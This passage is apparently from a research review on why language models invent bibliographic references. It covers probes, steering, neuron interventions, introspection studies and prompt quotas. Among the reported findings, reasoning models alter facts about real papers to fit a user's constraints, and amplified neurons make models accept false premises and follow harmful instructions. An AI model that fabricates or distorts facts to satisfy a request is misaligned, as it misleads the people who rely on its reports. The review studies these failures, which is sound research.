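In the same experiments, the researchers tested whether the signal is available only from the model that wrote the text. Each of five models read the others' answers, and the researchers applied the reader's probe, in the version with adapters. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the reader's own answers, so most of what the probe detects is available to another model that sees only the finished text. Probes in larger models did better, and text from smaller models was easier to judge. This suggests that the probes draw on the reader's knowledge as well as on wording, although the larger models also had larger adapters.

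Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to stop the model as soon as any token scored above a threshold, and replaced its answer with a statement such as "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally tried to answer about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for ordinary use. The loss might matter less for a reading list, where the model can replace a rejected title with another one.

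## Changing internal signals to see whether they cause fabrication

A probe may detect invented titles from information that the model doesn't use when it writes, in which case changing that information wouldn't change the output. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a successful probe shows what an observer can read, while an intervention tests what happens when the signal changes.

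In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model, let it write again and compare the results. One way is to add a direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, while the model is working:

new hidden state = h + α × d

Here h is the original hidden state, d is the direction and α sets the strength. This is called steering. Researchers can also multiply the output of chosen neurons (the model's simplest units), where 0 turns a neuron off and 4 makes its output four times as strong. Any large change can disturb a model, so researchers also need to try random changes of the same size. If those have the same effect, the effect isn't specific to the chosen signal.

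### Directions that mark known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals of whether a model knows a film, song, city or basketball player. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state into parts that people can often interpret:

hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a measures how strongly that direction is present. There are more directions than numbers in the hidden state, but training pushes most of the a's to zero for any given text. A few active directions account for most of the hidden state, and many of these directions each respond to one recognizable thing.

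The researchers asked Google's open Gemma 2 models for facts about 34,734 names. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then looked for directions that were active on one group but not the other in all four categories. One direction was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These invented titles closely resemble the near-miss titles that models often accept when asked whether a paper exists.

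The signal seems to track whether something is familiar to the model rather than whether it exists. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" direction was active on 53% of 283 real songs released after the training cutoff, and the "known" direction on 6%. The signal also reflects more than how predictable the words are, because its correlation with predictability was close to zero in ordinary text.

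To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on samples of 100 questions about unknown names. They also steered with ten random directions from the autoencoder for comparison. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline to answer nearly every time, and could also make it decline a question about a well-known player. Removing that direction from the model's parameters made it decline much less often. Adding the "known" direction had only a slight effect overall, although it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects of the "known" and "unknown" directions were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" direction didn't reduce refusals.

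Steering with the "unknown" direction also made later parts of the model use less information from the name in the question, which normally supplies the facts for an answer. This is a plausible explanation of how the signal leads the model to refuse.

However, the added direction was about twice as large as the hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues show how steering strength changed the answers to a question about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. Without steering, the model gave his birthplace as Berlin. At a strength of 400, it answered that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player, and from 700 on, its answers contained stray characters.

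*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a model towards familiarity raised the share of invented answers about unknown names from 27% to 100%. Steering it away from familiarity made it decline about 98% of the time when asked about 42 known names. The experiment used random changes of equal size as a control.

### Changes within the normal range

Steering this hard may set off processes that the signal never affects in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, using the directions that Ferrando and colleagues had found. Steering had a similar effect in their experiment, raising the share of questions about unknown names that Gemma 2 2B declined from 33% to 79%. They then set the "unknown" direction at the last token of the name to a value near the top of its normal range, and the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage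 points, which could easily be chance. Setting it to the much higher value that steering reaches raised the rate by 12 points.

The test can detect effects within the normal range. When Che and Li ran it with a direction for refusing instructions, refusals rose by 29 points.

They also copied the value of the "unknown" direction from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known names. Gemma declined questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. Copying the value reproduced only 12% of that difference, or about 3 points, which was not clearly above zero.

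Another test used things with two names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also known as BFP4F. Using the more familiar name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. When the researchers copied the whole hidden state from the familiar name to the rare one, they recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the "known" direction recovered none of it. So the hidden state contains information the model uses, but very little of it seems to lie in that direction.

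A direction based on the average difference between known and unknown names worked better, but not consistently. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value into questions about known names reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but removing it from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Later parts of a model can compensate for a change, so a weak effect from removal doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the signal.

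Changing an easily detected signal can also increase fabrication. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 real things and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.000). But when the researchers added the average difference between the groups to the model's hidden states, the model invented more answers instead of fewer.

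A direction built from words that typically open cautious answers, tilted slightly towards words that open refusals, worked better. On 30 questions about plausible but invented things, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", it raised the refusal rate from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. The samples are small, and names like Norlandia are easier to recognise as fake than a convincing made-up paper title. Still, the result suggests that a probe that accurately detects fabricated references may not provide a way to stop them.

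### How a familiar name can set off an answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They built a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model, which used 30 million features instead of neurons, and traced how these features influenced one another. They then tested their explanations by changing the same features in the real model.

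One group of features promotes answers such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". These "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar names and topics, suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because his name activates the "known answer" features. The model declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, because nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

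The same mechanism helps explain a wrong reference. The model declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. They attribute the wrong answer to the model recognizing Karpathy's name, which was enough to set off an answer even though it didn't know which papers he had written.

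The paper exists, so this was a reference with errors. An invented title could arise in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that. The experiment also concerns a name in the question, whereas a fabricated title first appears in the answer. A request for five books on operations research contains nothing unfamiliar, so a model that checks only the question might start its list even if it can recall only four.

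Another reason for caution is that the changes needed to affect the answers were large compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features also didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues write that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish come from that quarter.

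### Scaling the neurons linked to wrong references

Chen and colleagues are the only researchers here who intervened while a model was writing whole lists of references. After training their probes, Chen and colleagues looked for individual neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that were more active when a field was wrong. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to its layer's output:

score = size of the neuron's contribution / size of the layer's whole output

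The model has 1,769,472 such neurons. For each field, the researchers averaged the scores over the field's tokens and trained a classifier that gives most neurons a weight of zero. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that the classifier selected more than 60% of the time and treated as evidence of an error. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed, so the selection reflects a real pattern in the data.

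They then had the model write new references with these neurons silenced or amplified. As a control, they silenced equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the share of references with the field correct:

| Field | Unchanged | Its neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Its neurons amplified fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
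| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Amplifying the title neurons' output fourfold cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%. Chen and colleagues take the falls in all five fields as evidence that these neurons promote errors. They also point out that 99% of the outputs still had the required format, so the model had not broken down completely. But a model can keep the format and still lose much of its ability to recall titles. Doubling the title neurons' output lowered accuracy only to 73.2%, so most of the damage came at a strength that may be well outside the normal range. The researchers silenced random neurons as a control but didn't amplify them, so they can't rule out that amplifying 224 other active neurons fourfold would have done similar damage.

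The gains from silencing neurons are a better test, since a disrupted model is unlikely to become more accurate. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points for titles and 6.2 for authors. It hardly changed for DOIs, dropped slightly for years, and fell by 6 points for venues, which was no better than with random neurons.

The sample was also small. Each condition had about 100 references (two citation styles, ten topics and five references per request), so a gain of 6.5 points means six or seven more references. Even if the references were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so a gain of this size could easily be due to chance.

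Chen and colleagues instead compared silencing the selected neurons with silencing random ones, and got a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Their test counts each field as one observation and leaves out venue because it tied. If silencing the selected neurons made no difference, the chance that all four remaining fields would favour it is (1/2)⁴, or about 0.062. The test could not have given a lower value, so we can learn little from it about how strong the effect is.

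Comparing the title neurons with random neurons also makes the effect look larger than comparing them with the unchanged model. Silencing random neurons cut title accuracy by 16.4 points, a surprisingly large drop for about one neuron in 8,000. That drop accounts for most of the title neurons' 22.9-point advantage over the random ones.

Changes of around 6 points also appear where the theory doesn't predict them. Amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold, which should have caused errors, raised author accuracy to 23.7%, exactly as much as silencing the author neurons did. It also raised title accuracy to 80.4% and venue accuracy to 52.6%. Chen and colleagues describe some of these side effects as unexpected. The simplest explanation may be that almost any change to the model alters which papers it lists, and some lists happen to be more accurate than others.

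### What the selected neurons may do

Chen and colleagues adapted their method from *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict wrong answers to factual questions. Amplifying these neurons generally made models more compliant. The models became more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, to give up a correct answer when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. If the neurons in Qwen are similar, they may reflect a tendency to supply whatever the user asks for rather than a record of which titles are invented. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply turning such neurons up or down is not enough to control a model's errors.

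In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the method to Gemma 3 4B. The nine neurons they selected predicted wrong trivia answers quite well, with an AUC of 0.811. But silencing them lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. The researchers note that they can't rule out that silencing the neurons damaged the model generally.

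They also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions were strongly correlated with unselected neurons. The method may therefore pick a few members of a large group that carry much the same information. Silencing those few would leave the rest active, which could be one reason the effects are small. Chen and colleagues used a selection method that handles correlated neurons better, but they don't report a comparable check.

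### Stored but held back, or never stored

Silencing the selected neurons reduced Qwen's errors only modestly, even if the gains are real. The share of wrong titles fell by 6.5 percentage points from 23.7%, or about a quarter of the errors. The share of wrong author lists fell by 6.2 points from 82.5%, or about one error in thirteen. If Qwen had stored the right details for most of its wrong references and these neurons were suppressing them, silencing the neurons should have corrected more of the errors. The most natural reading is that the model had never stored most of the missing author lists, or had stored them too weakly to recall.

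The small gains are evidence against a store of correct references that silencing a few hundred neurons would release, but they don't rule out other kinds of hidden knowledge. Other neurons may also suppress details. A model can also fail to retrieve a detail that nothing is suppressing, which may be why GPT-4o often recognized an obscure paper's authors but couldn't name them.

These results are also weak evidence about whether the model can tell that a title is invented, because an internal signal that a title is unfamiliar doesn't depend on knowing a correct one. A model that acted on this signal would ideally list fewer references, but Chen and colleagues asked for a fixed number and measured only how many were correct. The experiments on names measured whether a model declines to answer, but they didn't involve writing a bibliography.

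A more direct test would let the model list fewer works than the user requested. Researchers would find a signal that separates real from invented titles as the model begins to write them, and change it within its normal range. If the model then dropped invented titles but kept real ones, and random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, this would show that changing the signal can prevent fabrication. To show that the model already relies on the signal, researchers would also have to remove it in cases where the model normally stops listing works on its own, and check whether the model then invented a title.

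## Ruling out other explanations for a good self-check score

Researchers can also test what explains a good self-check score without examining the model's internals. For each alternative explanation, they compare the self-check with a baseline that uses only the information that explanation depends on. Invented references may look different from real ones, or the real ones may be so famous that recognizing them takes little knowledge. The model may also judge references by how plausible they sound, or have no information that another model couldn't get from reading the same list.

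### Cues in the text

Naser's text-only classifier shows how well a reference's appearance alone can predict whether it is fabricated. It uses 27 simple features of each reference, such as title length, number of authors, year, and whether the journal's name contains "International". Logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features, had an AUC of 0.726. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and so can use interactions between features, reached 0.876.

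No single feature was very informative, and the best one, the year, had an AUC of 0.619 by itself. References labelled fabricated were on average about a year more recent than verified ones and listed 1.81 authors instead of 2.07. Only 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the verified ones. These differences carry over fairly well between models. When Naser trained the classifier on nine models' references and tested it on the tenth model's, the AUC averaged 0.834, though it ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

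In the 2023 test by Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4's best direct query had an AUC of 0.887 and its indirect query 0.878. Both are barely higher than the classifier's AUC, but the scores can't be ranked because the two tests used very different data. GPT-4 judged computer science titles it had written itself, labeled by web search, while the classifier judged full references from ten other models in four fields, labeled by database matches. GPT-4 was also given no authors or years, so the classifier's most informative cues can't explain GPT-4's scores.

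The classifier may also have learned to recognize untidy references, because of how Naser labelled them. The labels depend on a match score that gives a weight of 60% to the title, 20% to the authors and 20% to the year. Suppose a model cites a real paper with the right year but a slightly wrong title, which has a similarity of 0.9. With the right authors, the reference scores 94 and counts as verified. With no authors, it scores 74 and counts as fabricated. But the classifier's score may also understate how well fabricated references can be detected from appearances, because its 27 features describe a reference only crudely. A language model can also use clues such as a generic title or listed authors who work in another field, so it might score above 0.876 on appearances alone.

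A fair test would run the self-check and the classifier on the same references with the same labels. Calculating the self-check's AUC within groups of references that have similar classifier scores would be more informative than comparing overall AUCs, because two methods can tie overall while relying on different information. If that AUC fell to about 0.5, the self-check would have added nothing to the cues in the text.

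Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with HALLMARK. They trained a logistic regression on eight features, including the length of the title, the number of authors, the year and whether the entry had a DOI. It classified 58.8% of the entries correctly, compared with 54.2% for calling every entry faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 88% right on the same entries, so it must have used something besides these features. DeepSeek-V3.2 got about 63% right, not much better than the regression.

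However, logistic regression was also the weakest of Naser's methods, so gradient boosting might have found more in HALLMARK too. Most of HALLMARK's faulty entries are real entries with a detail changed, so they still look mostly real. References that a model invents from nothing may be easier to detect from surface features. Even in HALLMARK, some kinds of fault leave clear traces. Kim and colleagues trained another surface classifier on real works cited with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. It caught 47% of them and wrongly flagged only 4.5% of the valid entries.

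An audit found that 27 of HALLMARK's supposedly fabricated entries were real papers. These entries make it possible to test whether a model is judging how a reference looks or whether the paper exists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 19 of them (70%), compared with 16% of valid entries overall. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 8. Sonnet may have been reacting to the style of a model-written reference. But the papers may also be obscure, in which case a model that relied on memory would reject them too.

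Of the entries that language models had written as fiction, GPT-5.1 flagged 59 of the 90 that were fictional and 10 of the 23 that turned out to be real. The style of model-written references is unlikely to explain this difference of 22 percentage points, because both groups were produced in much the same way. With only 23 real papers, however, the difference could still be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also removed one field at a time from 150 entries to see which fields mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.5% of the valid entries when they were complete, 50% when they had no title, and 33% when they had no authors. Removing the venue hardly changed the rate. They conclude that models rely on the content of the title and authors rather than on formatting. But a reference with no title looks faulty even to someone who doesn't know the paper, so some of the increase may have nothing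 to do with what the model knows.

### Famous works

The real works in a model's list tend to be famous, as the citation counts in Naser's data showed, and famous works are the easiest to recognize. A check can get a high AUC from them alone. Suppose it recognizes every famous work but can only guess about obscure ones. If 80% of the real works in a list are famous, then

AUC = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

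This score is about as good as GPT-4's, even though the check is useless for obscure works. If only 20% of the real works in a bibliography were famous, the same check would have an AUC of 0.60.

The age of the requested work has a similar effect. Naser asked for "recent and influential" references in some prompts and "seminal and foundational" ones in others. For all ten models, the share of references labelled fabricated was 12 to 24 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for recent work.

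Recognizing a famous book still takes memory, but fame limits which references that memory covers. Fame also makes a probe's score harder to interpret, because a probe trained on a model's own lists might learn to detect whether a reference is well known instead of whether it is real. Something similar may happen with factual questions. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced such questions to their names and nouns, the shortened questions kept much of their ability to predict whether a model would answer correctly, which suggests that familiar names account for a good deal of the signal.

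The obvious control is to match real and fabricated references by age and citation count. Matching by age is easy because nearly every reference gives a year, but a work that doesn't exist normally has no citations to match. One solution is to sort the real works into bands by citation count and compare each band with the same set of fabricated references. The AUC for the least cited band would then show whether the check works for little-cited works. If a fabricated reference is an altered version of a real one, researchers can match the original paper's citation count instead. A check that responded only to fame would accept "Attention Is All You Want" because it resembles a famous title, and slightly altered titles are indeed among the faults that models most often miss.

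None of the self-check tests described so far controls for citation count. HALLMARK partly controls for age and field, because nearly all its valid entries come from five conferences over three years and its altered entries are also based on real papers. An indirect query about authors would probably do badly in the lowest citation band, because the models Zhong and colleagues tested could rarely name who wrote little-cited papers.

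### Memory or plausibility

A model can also accept a real reference without recalling it, because nothing about it seems wrong. Kim and colleagues tested this on 150 real machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model for its usual verdict on the reference. Separately, they gave it only the title and year and asked for the authors and venue. They counted a paper as recalled if at least half of the distinct surnames across the true and generated author lists appeared in both.

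| Model | Papers recalled | Papers flagged | Accepted when recalled | Accepted when not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 92% | no cases | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 24% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 13% | 91% | 84% |

GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers and rejected nearly all of them. Claude Opus accepted most papers whether or not it could name the authors. Kim and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, meaning that Opus doesn't treat an unfamiliar paper as fake. Claude Sonnet's results are harder to interpret because it accepted far fewer of the papers it couldn't recall, but also declined to judge 24% of them.

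Testing on real papers alone can't establish that Opus is well calibrated. A model that called every reference valid would accept 100% of the papers it couldn't recall and score even better in this table. To rule out a bias towards "valid", the test also needs faulty references from the same years.

HALLMARK's set of recent references includes 148 faulty entries and 300 real papers. In a run earlier the same month, Opus flagged 71.6% of the faulty entries and only 7.3% of the real papers, so it wasn't accepting everything. GPT-5.1 flagged most entries of both kinds.

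Of the 148 faulty entries, 58 have the simplest kind of fault, such as placeholder author names or a future date, which is easy to catch without knowing the paper. If Opus caught all 58, it must also have caught about 48 of the other 90, or 53%. That is still far higher than the 7.3% of real papers it flagged, so a tendency to answer "valid" can't explain its results.

These rates don't show how Opus told the two groups apart. Opus may remember a paper even when it can't name the authors, and Kim and colleagues accept that their probe may underestimate memory for this reason. Opus may also be good at noticing mismatches, such as authors from one branch of machine learning on a paper from another. The faulty entries came from altering real ones, which can create such mismatches.

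Researchers could ask Opus about the original papers behind the altered entries to test whether it relies on memory or on a sense of what fits. If it caught swapped authors only when it could recall the original paper, that would suggest memory. If it caught them equally often when it couldn't, it would more likely be noticing that the names didn't fit the paper. The test set should also include papers that a model had invented while answering an ordinary request.

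Memory seems to matter for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 has a training cutoff about eleven months later than GPT-5.1's, and it flagged 28% of the real papers from 2024, while GPT-5.1 flagged 56%. Other differences between the two models could have contributed.

### An outside judge

Even if a model judges its references from memory, another model with a similar memory might do just as well. To test this, both models must judge the same list. Agrawal and colleagues had each model check only its own titles. Kim and colleagues used only outside judges for the references that ChatGPT had written. One of these judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught nearly all the fabricated works, so a model can score well on references it didn't write. But ChatGPT's models did not judge the same references, so we can't tell whether they would have done better.

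Researchers studying introspection in language models have made this comparison for other tasks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) count a fact as known by introspection if the model reports it correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. They tested whether models could predict their own answers. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if asked for the next country in a list. It could not write out the answer or any reasoning first.

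*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour from the same kind and number of examples. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

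In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a thousand answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of predicting itself. Its predictions still matched its new behaviour more often (35.4%) than its old behaviour (21.7%), which suggests it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

The ability was limited. Models could not predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers. Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out its answer and then extracting the feature, which would be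 feasible only for short answers. If so, a model might be able to predict that it would name a particular author, but probably not a long author list.

Song and colleagues dispute that such results show special access. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. After accounting for this similarity, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. The 2026 paper accepts that a model has privileged access to the concepts it has learned, but not that these experiments show any awareness of its own processing.

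Predicting whether an answer is correct is closer to checking a reference, and models have little or no advantage in doing this for their own answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to judge their own and each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Qwen, the stronger judge, was better than Llama even at judging Llama's answers, so the judge's strength mattered more than whether the answer was its own.

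Ashuach and colleagues looked for private information in hidden states by training probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or another model's. Over all questions, a model's own states generally gave no clear advantage. The researchers suspected that this was because the models tended to succeed on the same questions, agreeing about 80% of the time on factual ones. A probe could therefore predict one model's success from signs that the other would succeed.

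They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Here a model's own states predicted its success slightly better on factual questions, but not in mathematics. The advantage of about 5% mentioned earlier is a share of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Averaged over the layers, the significant gains in AUC were 0.015 to 0.034, although some single layers showed larger gains. The published figures imply that even the better probes had AUCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions. The models seem to have some private information, but it is of little practical use here.

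The advantage grew in the deeper layers, which Ashuach and colleagues take as a sign that it comes from what each model has memorized. If so, it may apply to references, since recalling who wrote a book also depends on memory.

Still, predicting a model's success differs from checking its references. Whether Llama will answer a question correctly depends partly on Llama, so its internals plausibly contain extra information about that, but whether a book exists doesn't depend on the model. An outside judge that has memorized the book will be right about it even if the model that cited it was guessing. The model that wrote the reference could have an advantage on obscure works that only it has memorized, or in telling whether it recalled a title or made it up. For someone who only wants a bibliography without fabricated references, a stronger model is probably a better judge than the model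 that wrote it.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* compares a model reporting on a sentence it has just written with the same model reading the prompt and sentence as an outsider, and with a different model reading them. This design could also test self-checks on references. If the model, reading as an outsider, judged its own references more accurately than a different model did, that would point to its particular memory. If it did better still in the original conversation, that would suggest that writing the reference left information that the text alone doesn't provide. Agrawal and colleagues compared answers across separate sessions, so their indirect query can't detect this second advantage.

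### Which claims the controls test

| Control | Claim it tests | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a text-only classifier | The model judges from memory of the works | The check does no better than chance among references with similar classifier scores |
| Sorting real works by citation count | The model separates real from fabricated references, including obscure ones | The AUC is near 0.5 for the least cited works |
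| Faulty references from the same years as the real ones | The model separates real from fabricated references | It accepts or rejects both kinds equally often |
| Recall of the original papers | The model judges from memory of the works | It catches swapped authors just as often when it can't recall the paper |
| Comparison with an outside judge | The model has access to something the judge lacks | The judge does at least as well on the same references |

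As long as the model is judging finished references, these controls can't test the remaining two claims, that the signal exists while the model is writing and that it could have stopped the writing. Ashuach and colleagues come closer to testing the first, because they probed the hidden states at the end of factual questions, before the model had written any of its answer. They found some information there about whether the answer would be right.

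## Why a model that can tell may still write the reference

Models can often identify the titles they invented, so Agrawal and colleagues inferred that the fault may lie in how a model generates text rather than in what it learned. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, saying that changing how a model generates text can certainly help, but that it is less clear whether its training also needs to change.

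The cautious version is hard to dispute, since software could have a model write twenty titles, run the self-check on each, and show the user only the ones that pass. But this would help regardless of why the model invented titles, so it wouldn't explain the cause. To show that the fault lies in generation, we need evidence that the information was available to the model as it wrote. The indirect query doesn't provide that evidence, because it compares answers from later sessions.

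Agrawal and colleagues used "generation" to mean decoding, the step in which software picks each word from the model's probabilities. Random picks can't be the main cause, because in the neuron experiments by Chen and colleagues the software always took the most probable next word, and about a quarter of the unaltered model's titles were still wrong.

### Committing to a title before it is complete

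The invented title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" differs from the title of a real book only in its last two words. Once an ordinary chat model has written those words, it can't delete them and can only continue or add a note of doubt.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens when a model commits to an answer too early. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. ChatGPT was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 16.6%.

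In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. Over all three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications in a new session, and ChatGPT 67%.

Both models are obsolete, but this is still a clear example of a model writing claims it rejects when asked about them separately. The percentages are a little less impressive than they look, because the justifications in the second step were all false and a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

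It is unclear how much of this carries over to references. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the models answering multi-step questions in a single step. When prompted to think step by step, the models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Recalling a title doesn't involve such steps. But the opening of a list also commits the model to continuing it. After "Here are five books" and the number 4, a fourth title is by far the most natural continuation, whether or not the model remembers one.

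Kalai and colleagues think it is a mistake to blame word-by-word writing, because in principle the probability of each word already takes into account everything that could follow it. A model whose probabilities matched the real literature would give ": A Survey" almost no chance after "Communication Complexity and Applications", and would never begin a title it couldn't finish. They leave aside the limits on what a model can compute in one step, so their objection doesn't apply to the prime numbers. It seems right for titles, because early commitment explains only why a model can't take the words back, not why those words were likely.

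### Requests for more titles than the model remembers

A request for a fixed number of references continues after the well-remembered ones run out. Chen and colleagues asked for lists of 5, 10 and 15, and multiplying each model's title accuracy by the length of the list gives the average number of correct titles:

| Model | List of 5 | List of 10 | List of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B base | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
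| Mistral Small 24B | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.3 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

When asked for fifteen titles instead of five, the Qwen3 model gave two more correct titles and eight more wrong ones. The small DeepSeek model added hardly any titles after the first five.

Chen and colleagues also found that, on average across all nine models, the first two references in a list were the most reliable. The error rate rose sharply at the third and then stayed about level. They infer that models generate their most reliably memorized references first.

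This pattern roughly explains the Qwen2.5-32B results in the table. If the first two titles were right 58% of the time and all later ones 37%, the averages would be close to the measured ones. But the pattern can't fully explain the Qwen3 model's results, because its first two titles would have to be right 112% of the time. Either its accuracy keeps falling after the third title, or asking for a longer list makes even the early titles worse.

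A quota also can't explain why a model invents the first or second title in its list. The results don't show whether the models would have stopped before inventing titles if the request had allowed a shorter list.

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (2025). They asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, for the identifiers (DOIs) of relevant papers. One version of the prompt required exactly three and forbade hedging. The other allowed up to three, or none with a statement of uncertainty. Under the looser prompt, the model supplied no identifiers and stated its uncertainty in nearly 75% of its answers. Under the strict prompt, it gave exactly three in 25 to 35% of its answers, depending on how much it reasoned first. Many of the others contained the forbidden hedging.

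So the same model often declined when it was allowed to, but tried harder to answer when it had no such option. This fits the idea that quotas push models past what they remember, but each condition had only 20 requests, and the scoring counted identifiers without checking that they were real. The model may also have declined out of general caution. To show that it could tell which papers it remembered, the researchers would have needed evidence that it still gave the identifiers it knew.

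Other requirements seem to have a similar effect. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims, so the systems may have done some of their inventing in the text instead of the bibliography.

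*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) tests how well GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash recommend papers that meet strict conditions, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). Without reasoning, the models broke the conditions 66 to 75% of the time but mostly got the facts about the papers right. With reasoning, they broke the conditions only 13 to 26% of the time, but they altered facts about known papers to make them fit and invented more papers. A model might recommend a real paper from 2019 but give its year as 2021 because the user had asked for 2021.

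This is stronger evidence than the self-checks that the fault lies in generation. The models could evidently state many of the correct details, and gave false ones when the request called for them. The evidence also counts against early commitment as the main cause of invented references. A model that reasons first can try a title and drop it before answering, yet here reasoning led to more fabrication.

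### A floor under the error rate, but no ceiling

Even a model under no pressure from the request would have to judge well in order to write well. To write only real titles, it must in effect decide for every possible title whether it is real. Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into the inequality quoted near the beginning:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

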